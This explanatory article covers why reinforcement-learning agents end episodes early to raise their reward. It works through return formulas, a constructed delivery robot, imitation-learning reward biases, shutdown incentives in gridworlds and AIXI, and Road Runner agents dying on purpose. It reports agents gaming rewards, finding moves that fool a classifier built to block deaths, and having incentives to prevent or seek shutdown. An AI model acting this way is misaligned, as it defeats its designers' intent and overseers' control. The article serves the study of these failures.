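# Reward hacking from episode time limits: why agents end episodes early, and how designers detect and prevent it

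## What is an episode time limit, and when is ending early reward hacking?

Some AI agents that learn by trial and error end their attempts at a task early because their scoring rules reward stopping more than continuing. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents in the Atari game *Road Runner* that learn to get their character killed at a precise moment so they can replay part of Level 1, which earns them more points than Level 2.

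Limits on how long an attempt may last are a normal part of training and testing agents. Whether ending early counts as a fault depends a good deal on what the limit is for.

### Agents, rewards and episodes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, improves by acting and receiving feedback. The agent acts in an *environment*, such as a game or a simulated floor for a simulated robot. At every step the agent picks an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a *reward*, which is a number and may be negative. The agent picks its actions using a rule called its *policy*, and training gradually changes the policy to bring in more reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward for putting a mug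 in the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

An *episode* is one run of the agent in its environment, from a starting state to an end, after which the environment resets for the next episode. A *time limit*, or cap, is the maximum number of steps an episode may last.

The quantity that the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. For an episode with a limit of *T* steps, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, define the return from step *t* as

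$$G_{t:T} = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1} R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward that arrives at step *i* (the first one counted, $R_{t+1}$, follows the action at step *t*), and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose five steps remain and each gives a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, or about 4.1. More distant rewards are reduced much further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, the hundredth reward from now counts for about 37% of its original value.

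Without a time limit, the sum of rewards could go on forever, and a discount factor below 1 keeps it finite. With a limit, the sum stops at *T* and later rewards don't count. Rewards also stop counting when an episode ends before *T*, because the usual convention treats the agent as stuck in a state that gives zero reward at every later step. Ending an episode early therefore increases the agent's total reward if the rewards from the remaining steps would have summed to less than zero.

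Researchers often train a policy on one reward total and evaluate it on another. In Atari research, the score is the undiscounted sum of rewards over one episode, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017). But most agents train on the discounted sum because they tend to play better that way.

### Why designers cap episodes

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can act forever. But researchers have only finite time for experiments, as Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gymnasium*, their paper on a widely used software library that connects agents to environments. Some games would also never end by themselves. In *Kangaroo*, for example, an agent can circle forever (*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, 2021). Even with time limits, training takes a lot of computation. The customary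 training run on one Atari game is 200 million frames, which Machado and colleagues put at about 38 days of play at normal speed.

Time limits also give the agent more varied experience. In one very long run, the agent can stay in a small part of the environment and learn a policy that works only there. Frequent restarts, especially from different starting points, expose it to more situations in the same number of steps. Pardo and colleagues think this is often more efficient than training with no limit.

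The last reason for a time limit is to compare agents, but researchers disagree about how long it should be. Machado and colleagues stop each Atari episode after 18,000 frames, which is five minutes of play, while other groups allow thirty. In games such as *Atlantis* and *Enduro*, a good agent never dies and its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) therefore estimates that a thirty-minute cap yields about six times the score of a five-minute one, so an Atari score means little unless the cap is also reported. The same paper argues for no cap at all, because human record holders had played for several hours and three leading agents had almost identical scores in *Atlantis* and *Video Pinball* only because they all reached the limit. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* rejects that proposal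 because of games like *Kangaroo*, and prefers thirty minutes because a cap also tests how quickly an agent collects its points.

### Three kinds of limit

Designers speak of a "time limit" in three quite different arrangements.

Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, because the designer wants the best result within a fixed period and doesn't care what happens afterwards. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, to travel as far as it could in 300 steps. They made it a *time-aware* agent by including the number of remaining steps in its input. It learned to hop forward efficiently and then, just before the limit, to throw itself forward and fall, gaining a little extra distance. They call this a "photo finish", and it is a good strategy for this task because nothing after step 300 matters.

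In other cases the limit exists only in training. The designer wants a robot that can hop indefinitely, and interrupts it only to vary its experience. The dive at step 300 is then a defect, because the robot would be lying on the ground at step 301. Training and use differ more clearly in another of Pardo and colleagues' tasks, in which a ball must push a cube to a target. The target moves each time the cube reaches it, so the task has no natural end. They cut training episodes off after 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and then tested the agent over 1,000 steps.

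In a third arrangement, many attempts share a fixed total budget of steps. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) gives each agent 1 million steps on each test level of the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games. An episode ends when the agent finishes the level, loses a life or reaches 4,500 steps, about five minutes of play. The budget therefore holds 222 full-length episodes, or more if the agent keeps dying. The score is the average reward per episode, so extra attempts give the agent more practice without adding points directly. Agents are also forbidden to use special commands to start a new episode early.

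Recent tests of vision-language models use shared budgets too. *VideoGameBench* (2025) lets a model keep playing after repeated game-overs until it has used 20 times the length of a walkthrough, which is almost five hours for *Civilization* and more than 226 hours for *Pokémon Crystal*. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives each model 30 seconds of play and resets the game immediately after a game over. A model that dies early in that window loses its position in the game but keeps its remaining time, which it would also lose if a game over ended the episode.

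Fu and colleagues chose the fixed window because the length of a run that lasts until game over depends on how cautiously the model plays, which makes the scores noisy. After the switch, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores across runs fell from 36.3 to 13.7 points in *Demon Attack* and from 106.6 to 86.6 in *Phoenix*. Its average score in *Demon Attack* also fell, from 70 to 41, which explains part of the drop in standard deviation there. When runs lasted until game over, adding a sentence to the prompt that put survival first raised Flash's average score in *Phoenix* from 177.9 to 195.4. This is weak evidence that caution drives the score, because the gain is small compared with the spread between runs. The same sentence also made Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning focus less on survival, which was the focus of 16 of 100 sampled passages, down from 34.

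### Termination and truncation

Software libraries record whether an episode ended because of the time limit or for another reason. *Termination* is an ending that is part of the task and depends on the state the agent has reached, usually success or failure. *Truncation*, or timeout, is an ending imposed from outside the task when the time limit runs out. In *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a simulated walking robot's episode terminates if the robot falls over and is truncated if it is still on its feet after 1,000 steps.

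OpenAI Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, did not clearly separate termination from truncation. Newer libraries do. *Jaxnasium* (2026), for example, reports them as two distinct signals at every step. The label affects bootstrapping, in which a learning algorithm updates its estimate for one state from its estimate for the next, and what the agent learns to do near the end of an episode. Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a race over a set number of laps. If the end of the last lap is a termination, the agent should drive as fast as possible, even if the car would crash just past the line. If it is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which is slower but safer.

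Neither term quite fits a deadline that is part of the task, because the clock ends the episode but the agent should treat that ending as final.

An agent *ends early* when it causes a termination before the time limit although it could have gone on.

### When ending early counts as reward hacking

*Reward hacking*, also known as specification gaming, means scoring well on the objective as written while missing what its designer wanted. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. It also gives a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues (2022), in which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward, which captures what the designer cares about.

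Ending early is reward hacking when the objective as written gives a higher return for quitting than for carrying on, and the designer did not want the agent to quit. Judging the second condition takes some knowledge of the designer's purpose, because the reward function contains only what the designer managed to write down. Dharna and colleagues describe the same gap between purpose and reward in *NetHack*, a dungeon game whose real goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom and bring it back. Researchers reward the game score instead, because agents achieve that goal too rarely to learn anything from a reward for it alone. Many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters, without making progress towards the amulet.

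Reward hacking can depend on the environment as well as the reward function. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without having to finish the race. Dharna and colleagues think the agent probably would not have learned this if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or the course had no lagoon. They conclude that designers have to examine the reward and the environment together. A time limit is part of the environment, so changing the limit, or what happens after an episode ends, can change which behaviour earns the most reward even if the reward function stays the same.

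Plenty of early endings are what the designer asked for. The Sonic benchmark pays a completion bonus of 1,000 points for finishing a level instantly, and the bonus shrinks steadily to zero at step 4,500, so an agent that finishes at step 1,500 collects about 667. It has ended the episode with two thirds of its time unused, and that is the point of the bonus. (Nichol and colleagues warn that discounting may hide the bonus from the agent in practice. At a discount factor of 0.99, a payment 1,500 steps away has less than a millionth of its face value.)

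Stopping can also be right when nothing useful is left to do. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points. Each move loses 1 point, standing still loses nothing, and an episode lasts three steps. On a square more than three moves from both goals, moving only loses points, so the best policy is to stay put, and the time-aware agent learned to do so. If the three-step limit existed only for training, staying put there would be a mistake, because an agent with more time should head for a goal. The agent's behavior would look the same in both cases.

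Ending an episode early through lack of skill is not reward hacking. A robot that topples over after 200 steps because it cannot balance loses reward by falling, and a better policy would have stayed upright under the same objective. Some failures of this sort look like quitting. In *Breakout*, the player must press a start button to serve a new ball after losing one. Fu and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes fail to press it when no text tells them that they have lost a life, and then sit idle for the rest of the 30 seconds with a score of 0 or 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.5 points without such messages and 2.3 with them. The idle model earned less than it would have by playing, so the scoring gave it no reason to stop.

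Comparing the return an agent gets by ending the episode with the return it could get by continuing therefore separates hacking from incompetence. This comparison can be hard to interpret because the return from continuing depends on how well the agent plays. Saunders and colleagues remark that a human player would never be stuck with the *Road Runner* trick, which gives a higher return only while the agent has not mastered Level 2.

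Some programs instead stall or run out the clock to avoid a bad ending. A 2013 program built to play Nintendo games stacked its *Tetris* pieces badly, paused the game just before the next piece would have ended it, and left it paused.

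## When does ending an episode early earn the highest total?

An agent that maximises its return should end an episode when the reward for ending is larger than the return it can expect from going on. To write this rule down, let $K(s)$ be the reward for ending the episode in state $s$, for instance −10 for a crash or 0 for simply leaving. Let $V(s,n)$ be the highest expected return from state $s$ with $n$ steps left before the cap. Then

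$$V(s,n) = \max\Big\{K(s),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V(s',n-1)\big]\Big\}, \qquad V(s,0)=0$$

where $r$ is the reward for action $a$, $s'$ is the state that the action leads to, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance. The agent should quit when the first term in the outer brackets is larger than the second.

The second term includes the option of quitting later, so an agent may continue partly because it can still quit in twenty steps. The cap enters the formula only through $n$. A longer cap changes the value of continuing but not the reward for ending, so whether it makes quitting more or less attractive depends on the rewards from the extra steps.

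### Why quitting never pays when no reward is negative

Suppose that every reward is zero or more, that the score is a plain sum of rewards (discounted or not), that quitting itself pays nothing, and that nothing after the end affects the score. Take any policy that quits after step $k$. Compare it with a policy that makes the same moves up to step $k$ and then does anything at all until the cap $T$. Their returns are

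$$G_{\text{quit}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma^{i-1}R_i, \qquad G_{\text{continue}} = G_{\text{quit}} + \sum_{i=k+1}^{T}\gamma^{i-1}R_i$$

The last sum has no negative terms, so continuing earns at least as much as quitting. This holds for every value of $T$, and it also holds on average when outcomes are random. The proof doesn't assume a skilled agent, because the moves after step $k$ may be random.

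If an agent has never found the one reward in its environment, its estimated return is zero whether it quits or continues, and a learning algorithm may settle on either behaviour. Ending early can also be worthwhile when the ending itself gives a reward. A goal that ends the episode and gives a reward of 50 is worth reaching quickly if waiting earns nothing.

Even when no reward is negative, risking an early end to the episode can be worthwhile for a larger reward. Pardo and colleagues built a task in which a car starts in a queue, nine slots from an exit that gives a reward of 1. Staying in the queue moves the car forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a collision with probability 0.1, which ends the episode with no reward. One slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better because it succeeds with probability 0.8 rather than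 0.5. With two steps left, waiting first and then overtaking if necessary succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Overtaking first succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, if the car keeps its place in the remaining tenth of cases. The better move therefore changes from waiting to overtaking at the last step, so the agent accepts more danger as time runs out.

Designers use the same arithmetic to discourage failure. *DeepMimic* (2018), a system that trains simulated characters to perform physical skills, ends an episode when the character's torso or head touches the ground, and the character gets no reward for the rest of the episode. This deters falling because the character would have earned reward on the steps it misses. If every step carried a penalty instead, falling would let the character avoid the remaining penalties.

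Losing future reward can deter an agent from ending an episode more strongly than a designer intends. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes training in which an expert could end an episode with an emergency stop. Although interventions carried zero reward throughout, the policy learned to avoid stops at the expense of everything else, and its success rate collapsed. The paper explains that the policy could not collect any of its other reward terms once an episode had ended.

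Ending an episode early can raise the agent's score only if one of the proof's conditions fails. In the simplest case, the remaining rewards are negative on average. Alternatively, the agent may gain something after the episode ends, such as the replay that made dying worthwhile in *Road Runner*, or the score may not be a plain sum of rewards, as in one driving benchmark.

### A delivery robot with a step cost

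In a constructed example, a delivery robot loses 0.1 reward at every step, a penalty its designer added to encourage speed. A crash subtracts 10 from its reward and ends the episode. A delivery takes 50 steps, earns 10 and ends the episode. The robot succeeds in delivering with probability $p$, and otherwise wanders until the step limit $T$.

If the robot crashes at once, its return is −10 (leaving out the step cost of that one move). A successful delivery returns 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5, and a failed attempt returns −0.1$T$. The expected return from trying is therefore

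$$5p - 0.1T(1-p)$$

Setting this equal to −10 and solving for $p$ gives the break-even probability of success:

$$p = \frac{0.1T - 10}{0.1T + 5}$$

Below this value crashing earns more than trying, and above it trying earns more.

| Cap $T$ (steps) | Return from a failed attempt | Break-even $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −10 | 0 |
| 200 | −20 | 0.40 |
| 400 | −40 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | −100 | 0.86 |

With a cap of 100 or less, a failed attempt loses no more reward than a crash, so even a robot that never delivers gains nothing by crashing. Above 100, the break-even probability of success rises towards 1 as the cap gets longer. A robot that succeeds half the time expects −7.5 from trying when the cap is 200, which is better than crashing. When the cap is 400, it expects −17.5, which is worse. A longer cap therefore strengthens the incentive to crash when there is a step penalty, especially for robots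 that rarely succeed. With no step penalty, a failed attempt would lose nothing, so crashing would never earn more than trying, however long the cap.

The formula compares two fixed plans, but a robot that notices at step 50 that its delivery has failed can apply the stopping rule again. Continuing to the cap would lose it another 0.1($T$ − 50) and crashing would lose it 10, so crashing is better when the cap is longer than 150 steps. The plan "try, and crash if the delivery fails" has an expected return of 5$p$ − 15(1 − $p$), which beats crashing at the start when $p$ is above 0.25. The break-even probability for this robot therefore never rises above 0.25, however long the cap. But even a skilled robot now crashes whenever it fails. With a cap of 400 and $p$ = 0.9, it crashes in one episode out of ten and earns 3 on average, compared with 0.5 if it continued to the cap after each failure.

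Discounting can remove the incentive to crash. At a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 0.1 per step adds up to $10(1 - 0.99^T)$ over $T$ steps, which is always less than the crash penalty of 10. A robot trained on this discounted sum therefore never gains by crashing, whatever the cap. But if an evaluator adds up the undiscounted rewards, a robot that cannot succeed still scores higher by crashing at any cap above 100 steps. At a discount factor of 0.999, a failed attempt costs about 18 with a cap of 200 and about 33 with a cap of 400, so the robot again has an incentive to crash.

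The success probability also changes during training. It usually starts near zero, when crashing looks best. But a robot that always crashes gets no practice at delivering, so it may never learn that a reliable delivery returns 5 at every cap in the table, 15 more than a crash.

Irpan (2018), who worked on reinforcement learning at Google Brain, describes a colleague's real agent that behaved much like this robot. The colleague was training it to navigate a room, and an episode ended without penalty if the agent walked out of bounds. Negative rewards were common and positive ones too hard to get, so the agent learned to leave the room. Irpan heard the story second-hand and gives no numbers, but the incentive he describes follows from the stopping rule with $K = 0$.

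Irpan also warns against reading too much cunning into odd behaviour. He regards reward hacking as the exception, and thinks agents much more often get stuck in a poor strategy because they explored too little. A crashing delivery robot is stuck in this way if more training would have taught it to deliver, and is reward hacking if not.

### What adding a constant does

Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best choice of actions unchanged only when the agent has no control over how long the episode lasts.

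If rewards are undiscounted and every episode from a given state has the same length $N$, adding $c$ to each reward changes every return by $cN$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If episodes can have different lengths, each return changes by $c$ times the episode's length, so a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

The constructed robot example shows both cases. The table gives the robot's returns with a cap of 200 steps, first with the original step penalty of 0.1, then with 0.1 added to every step's reward (making it 0), and then with 0.2 added (making it +0.1). In the lower three rows, the episode always lasts 200 steps, and the robot keeps receiving the step reward after a crash or a delivery.

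| Plan | Steps | Step reward −0.1 | Step reward 0 | Step reward +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, episode ends | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Deliver, episode ends | 50 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Run to the cap | 200 | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| Crash, then wait | 200 | −30 | −10 | 10 |
| Deliver, then wait | 200 | −10 | 10 | 30 |
| Run to the cap | 200 | −20 | 0 | 20 |

When all episodes last 200 steps, delivering earns the most, running to the cap comes second and crashing earns the least, whatever the step reward. When the episode can end early, the order depends on the step reward. Crashing earns more than running to the cap under the original step penalty, but not when the penalty is removed. With a step reward of 0.1, the robot earns more by wandering for all 200 steps than by delivering.

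*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an even simpler case. In a small grid, an agent loses 1 for each step until it reaches a goal, so it takes the shortest route there. If the designer changes the −1 to +1, the best policy avoids the goal for as long as possible.

Knox and colleagues are concerned with systems that learn the reward function from people. Usually, a person picks the better of two short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm looks for rewards that explain the choices. The algorithm assumes that the probability of choosing a clip depends on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Because the clips have the same length, a constant added to every reward cancels out of that difference. The person's choices therefore carry no information about the constant, yet it may decide whether the trained agent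 finishes its task, stalls or ends the episode early. Knox and colleagues report that this problem showed up dramatically in their own experiments. They suspect it partly explains why researchers in this field so often force every episode to the same length.

A similar problem arises when an agent learns by imitating an expert. In *generative adversarial imitation learning*, or GAIL, a classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. Its output $D$ is close to 1 for a step that looks like the expert's, and the agent earns more reward when $D$ is higher. Programmers have used both $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and $\log D$, which is never positive, as the reward. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the first formula therefore rewards the agent for staying in the episode and the second penalizes it for staying, no matter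 what the expert did.

To test the effect of the reward's sign alone, one experiment replaced the trained classifier with one that always output 0.5, which makes the reward the same positive number at every step. On the one-legged robot Hopper, without any demonstrations, the agent still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score. It also beat an agent that copied the expert's actions directly. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so a constant reward for every step is enough to teach the agent a fair amount about staying up.

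Positive rewards do harm when the task is to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues describe an example with three states, in which the expert goes from the first to the second and then to the goal. An agent could instead return from the second state to the first once before finishing. At a discount factor of 0.99, this detour lowers the discounted total only if the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for the final move. With a fully trained classifier, that ratio is about 63%, so the agent gains by looping.

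A third formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can give positive or negative rewards. Early in training, the classifier easily recognises the clumsy agent, so most rewards are negative. Like the delivery robot, agents then commonly learn to end the episode early to avoid further penalties, before they have learned to imitate the expert.

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in isolation in *DERAIL*, a set of small diagnostic tasks for such algorithms. In their task an agent either moves back and forth between two states until the time limit or steps into a third state, which ends the episode. In one version every reward is +1, so the best policy is to keep going. In the other every reward is −1, so the best policy is to end at once. They ran three supposedly equivalent implementations of GAIL. Two matched the expert in the +1 version and did worse than random play in the −1 version.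 The third succeeded in the −1 version and failed in the +1 version. A benchmark will therefore make an implementation look better than it is if the right behaviour happens to be the one the implementation is already biased towards.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these tendencies *survival bias* and *termination bias*. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds that termination bias is a particular danger when an episode can end in several ways. If a task can end in death as well as at the goal, heavy penalties per step may push the agent towards the shortest route to any ending. The delivery robot faces this problem because its good ending takes longer to reach than its bad one.

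Some additions to the reward don't change which policies are best, even when episodes vary in length. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this is true of adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$, the *potential*, is any function that gives each state a number, such as how close it is to the goal. When the additions are summed over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the potentials of the first and last states. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, in tasks that end, the leftover term must also not depend on what the agent did. Designers usually meet this condition by setting the potential to zero at every terminal state.

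Suppose the delivery robot's designer uses a potential that rises from 0 at the depot to 8 at the customer's door, but forgets to set it to zero for a crash. Without discounting, a robot that drives to the door and crashes there at step 49 keeps the 8 points, so its return is 8 − 10 − 4.9 = −6.9. With the correct potential, the robot loses those 8 points when it crashes, so its return is −14.9.

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is unsafe by the same theorem, because it amounts to using the potential $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, including terminal states, where the potential should be zero. To correct this, the designer would have to add $c/(1-\gamma)$ instead of $c$ to the reward of the final step. For $c = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, that is 10, the discounted total of receiving 0.1 at every step forever.

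### Shutdown and death

Shutting an agent down also ends its episode. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments from DeepMind, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) consider an agent that gets a return of 0 after shutdown. Such an agent can gain by preventing shutdown if it expects a positive return from continuing, and by causing it if it expects a negative one. It is indifferent only if the expected return from continuing is exactly zero.

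With their default rewards, an agent loses 1 per step, gains 50 at the goal, and has at most 100 steps. If it is sure to reach the goal in 10 steps, it expects 40 and should avoid a shutdown worth 0. If it cannot reach the goal, it expects to lose 1 for every remaining step and should seek the shutdown. It has no preference only if it is sure to reach the goal in exactly 50 steps. The designer wants the agent to be indifferent in all three situations, a property researchers call *safe interruptibility*.

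In the environment that Leike and colleagues built to test for this, an interrupted agent stays stuck until the step cap and keeps losing 1 per step, instead of the episode ending. The direct path to the goal crosses a square that interrupts the agent half the time, and a detour to a button prevents this. If the direct path took 10 steps and the detour 20 (lengths chosen for illustration), then with a cap of 100 steps the direct path would return 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−100) = −30 on average and the detour 30. Because the time limit determines how much an interrupted agent loses, lowering the cap to 30 steps would raise the direct path's average return to 5. The detour would still be better, but by much less.

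In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a version of the rule for AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any environment a computer program could simulate. No real computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it to study what a highly capable reward-maximiser would do. AIXI has no episodes and alternates between taking actions and receiving *percepts*, each made up of an observation and a reward.

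AIXI's model of the world is a *semimeasure*, a set of probabilities that may add up to less than 1. After a given history $h$ and action $a$, the shortfall is

$$L(h,a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h,a)$$

where $\nu(e \mid h,a)$ is the probability of receiving percept $e$ next. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. By their definition an agent dies at a given time if the environment produces no percept, since without one the agent has nothing to respond to and can take no further action.

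They also consider death as a state that the agent can never leave, in which it receives the same percept forever. They prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves identically under both definitions if the reward in the death state is 0. Nobody has to write this zero into the agent's reward function, because missing percepts add nothing to a sum.

The main results are for a version of the agent that already knows its environment. If all rewards are zero or more, this agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, as long as some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Both results follow from the stopping rule with $K = 0$, because certain death is worth 0, which is less than any positive expected value and more than any negative one. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that a range of 0 to 1 becomes −1 to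 0, therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best. Martin and colleagues call this very unusual, because rescaling or shifting all rewards normally leaves such an agent's behaviour unchanged.

They tentatively suggest a use for the result. A designer could deliberately give an agent negative rewards so that it would shut itself down once it became capable enough to do so, before it grew dangerous. They admit that an agent trying to destroy itself would also be a safety risk.

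The theorems cover only cases where death is certain. When death is only a risk, the agent has to weigh it against the possible gain. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one either gives a reward of 2 or ends everything, with equal probability. Rewards count half as much with each later step. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If the risky action's reward were more than 3, it would be the better choice, even though all rewards are positive.

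Wyeth and Hutter question whether the shortfall has anything to do with death. AIXI combines the predictions of many programs, and part of the shortfall arises because some of these programs stop producing predictions. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that this tends to coincide with a chance of dying. They propose treating the shortfall as ignorance instead, so that the missing probability could belong to any continuation. One way to act on this is to assume the worst continuation. When the lowest possible reward is 0, that means a reward of 0 for ever, and both interpretations give the same values. When rewards run from −1 to 0, it means −1 for ever, and the agent no longer has a reason to seek an action after which its model predicts nothing. The death-seeking result therefore depends on the interpretation, although Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating the shortfall as ignorance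 doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

This dispute matters little for agents that train in episodes, because their episodes end and the standard algorithms count all reward after the end as zero. These agents can also go through thousands of endings in training and learn which actions cause them and how much reward they lose, whereas AIXI lives only once. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI grows steadily more confident that it is safe simply because it is still alive, even if the true risk of death never falls.

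### Why a cap can favour a smaller goal

A cap can change what an agent aims for without making it quit. Suppose the delivery robot can also serve a second customer, 120 steps away, for a reward of 30, and is sure to reach either customer if the cap allows. The far delivery returns 30 − 12 = 18 and the near one returns 5. With a cap of at least 120 steps, the robot should go to the far customer. With a cap of 100, it would run out of time on the way and lose 10, so it should make the near delivery, which ends the episode at step 50.

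This is the right decision under the stated objective, which counts only rewards that arrive before the cap. Pardo and colleagues found the same behaviour in a grid with a three-step limit and goals worth 50 and 20, where the time-aware agent went to the nearest goal if it had time to get there. When they trained the agent to include rewards beyond the limit in its estimates, it learned to go for the goal worth 50 from everywhere. Consider a square two moves from the smaller goal and five from the larger. Without a limit, the smaller goal gives a total of 18 and the larger gives 45. With three steps, the agent can't reach the larger goal, so 18 is the best it can do.

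The best action can therefore depend on the time left as well as on the state, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes for any agent that maximises reward over a fixed number of steps. Pardo and colleagues' simplest example has two states. The agent starts in the first, where waiting gives no reward and jumping to the second gives a reward of 1. The second is a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every step until the time limit. Jumping with two steps left earns 1 − 1 = 0, and jumping earlier earns less. Jumping on the last step earns 1, because the episode ends before the trap gives any negative reward. The best policy is to wait until that step and then jump.

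## Why would a game-playing agent get itself killed to score more?

In the Atari game *Road Runner*, the player steers a bird along a desert road while a coyote chases it. Points are the only reward. Gymnasium's *road runner* page lists 100 for each pile of birdseed, 200 for getting the coyote hit by a mine or a rock, and 1,000 for getting it hit by a truck. Nothing on the list takes points away. The player starts with three lives, according to *OCAtari* (2023), a paper on object-based versions of the Atari games, and the bird loses one when the coyote catches it, a truck hits it or it falls off a cliff.

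An agent trained on this score can learn to die on purpose. Until it has mastered Level 2, it scores more by dying at the right moment and replaying Level 1 than by moving on.

Saunders and colleagues call this the "Score Exploit" and credit *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), which sorts Atari games by how hard they are to explore. That paper defines a score exploit as any strategy that maximises the score without achieving the game's stated objective. It lists eight games, including *Road Runner*, *Kangaroo* and *Seaquest*, in which agents find such a strategy just by trying occasional random moves.

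Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) came across the *Road Runner* exploit in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, while training agents partly on recordings of human play. They write that agents typically reach superhuman scores with an exploit "that differs greatly from human play", but they don't describe it. The recordings covered only 5,574 steps, the fewest for any of their 42 games, and the human player's best score was 20,200. The agent still beat that score. For the first 36 million steps of training, it also did better than an agent without recordings, and after that the two were level. The researchers don't say whether their agent used the exploit, though its final score suggests it did.

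### Blocking the deaths

Saunders and colleagues wanted to find out whether an agent could learn a task without making a single catastrophic mistake. For *Road Runner*, they counted every death on Level 1 as a catastrophe, because the bird can easily avoid the coyote there by running away.

A new agent began by playing a slowed-down version of the game while one of the researchers watched every frame for 4.5 hours and blocked any action that was about to kill the bird. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. When the Blocker rejected an action, the agent received a penalty and had to choose again.

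The agent rarely died at first, but after 16 million frames its death rate rose almost to that of an agent without supervision. Videos showed that the Blocker still prevented the usual exploit, but the agent had found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote to kill it. The classifier presumably missed this because the bird looks different in that position than it does in the training data.

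The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then retrained it.

| Supervision | Deaths per frame | Average frames between deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 |
| First Blocker | 0.002 | 500 |
| Blocker with corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

The corrected Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 50 compared with no supervision, but the agent still died sometimes. Training leads the agent to exploit the errors of a classifier like this. The agent loses points for trying a fatal move that the Blocker recognises, but when the Blocker misses one that leads to a replay, the agent collects the extra points and learns to repeat the move. Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as randomly searching for inputs that fool the classifier.

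The death rates include accidents, so they don't measure how often agents used the exploit. The death rate spiked several times before the 16-million-frame mark, but the agent's reward fell each time, so Saunders and colleagues don't count those deaths as uses of the exploit.

They also trained an agent that nobody blocked after the first 4.5 hours, but that was penalized for each death on Level 1. The penalty was 15,000 larger than the highest return the agent could earn in an episode, so no replay could make up for it. The agent died far less often than one without supervision, but it never stopped dying completely. At random times it got stuck with a policy that killed the bird quickly and lost large amounts of reward. Reward hacking cannot explain these deaths, because they lowered the return.

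A test in the game *Pong* suggests a cause. The catastrophe in that game was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. After mastering the game, the agent still attempted this in about 1.2% of episodes. The rate fell to 0.3% when the researchers switched learning off, and to zero when the agent also always took its most probable action. They concluded that the agent kept forgetting how bad the move was and had to repeat it to relearn this. They didn't run the same test in *Road Runner*, so forgetting is only a plausible explanation for the deaths there.

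### When replaying earns more than pressing on

A made-up example shows when a replay is worth the time it takes. Suppose an agent has 3,000 steps in total. The first stretch of the game takes 100 steps and gives 100 points, and if the agent dies at the end of it, it can be back at the start 50 steps later. The next level is harder, and the agent earns only 0.2 points per step there.

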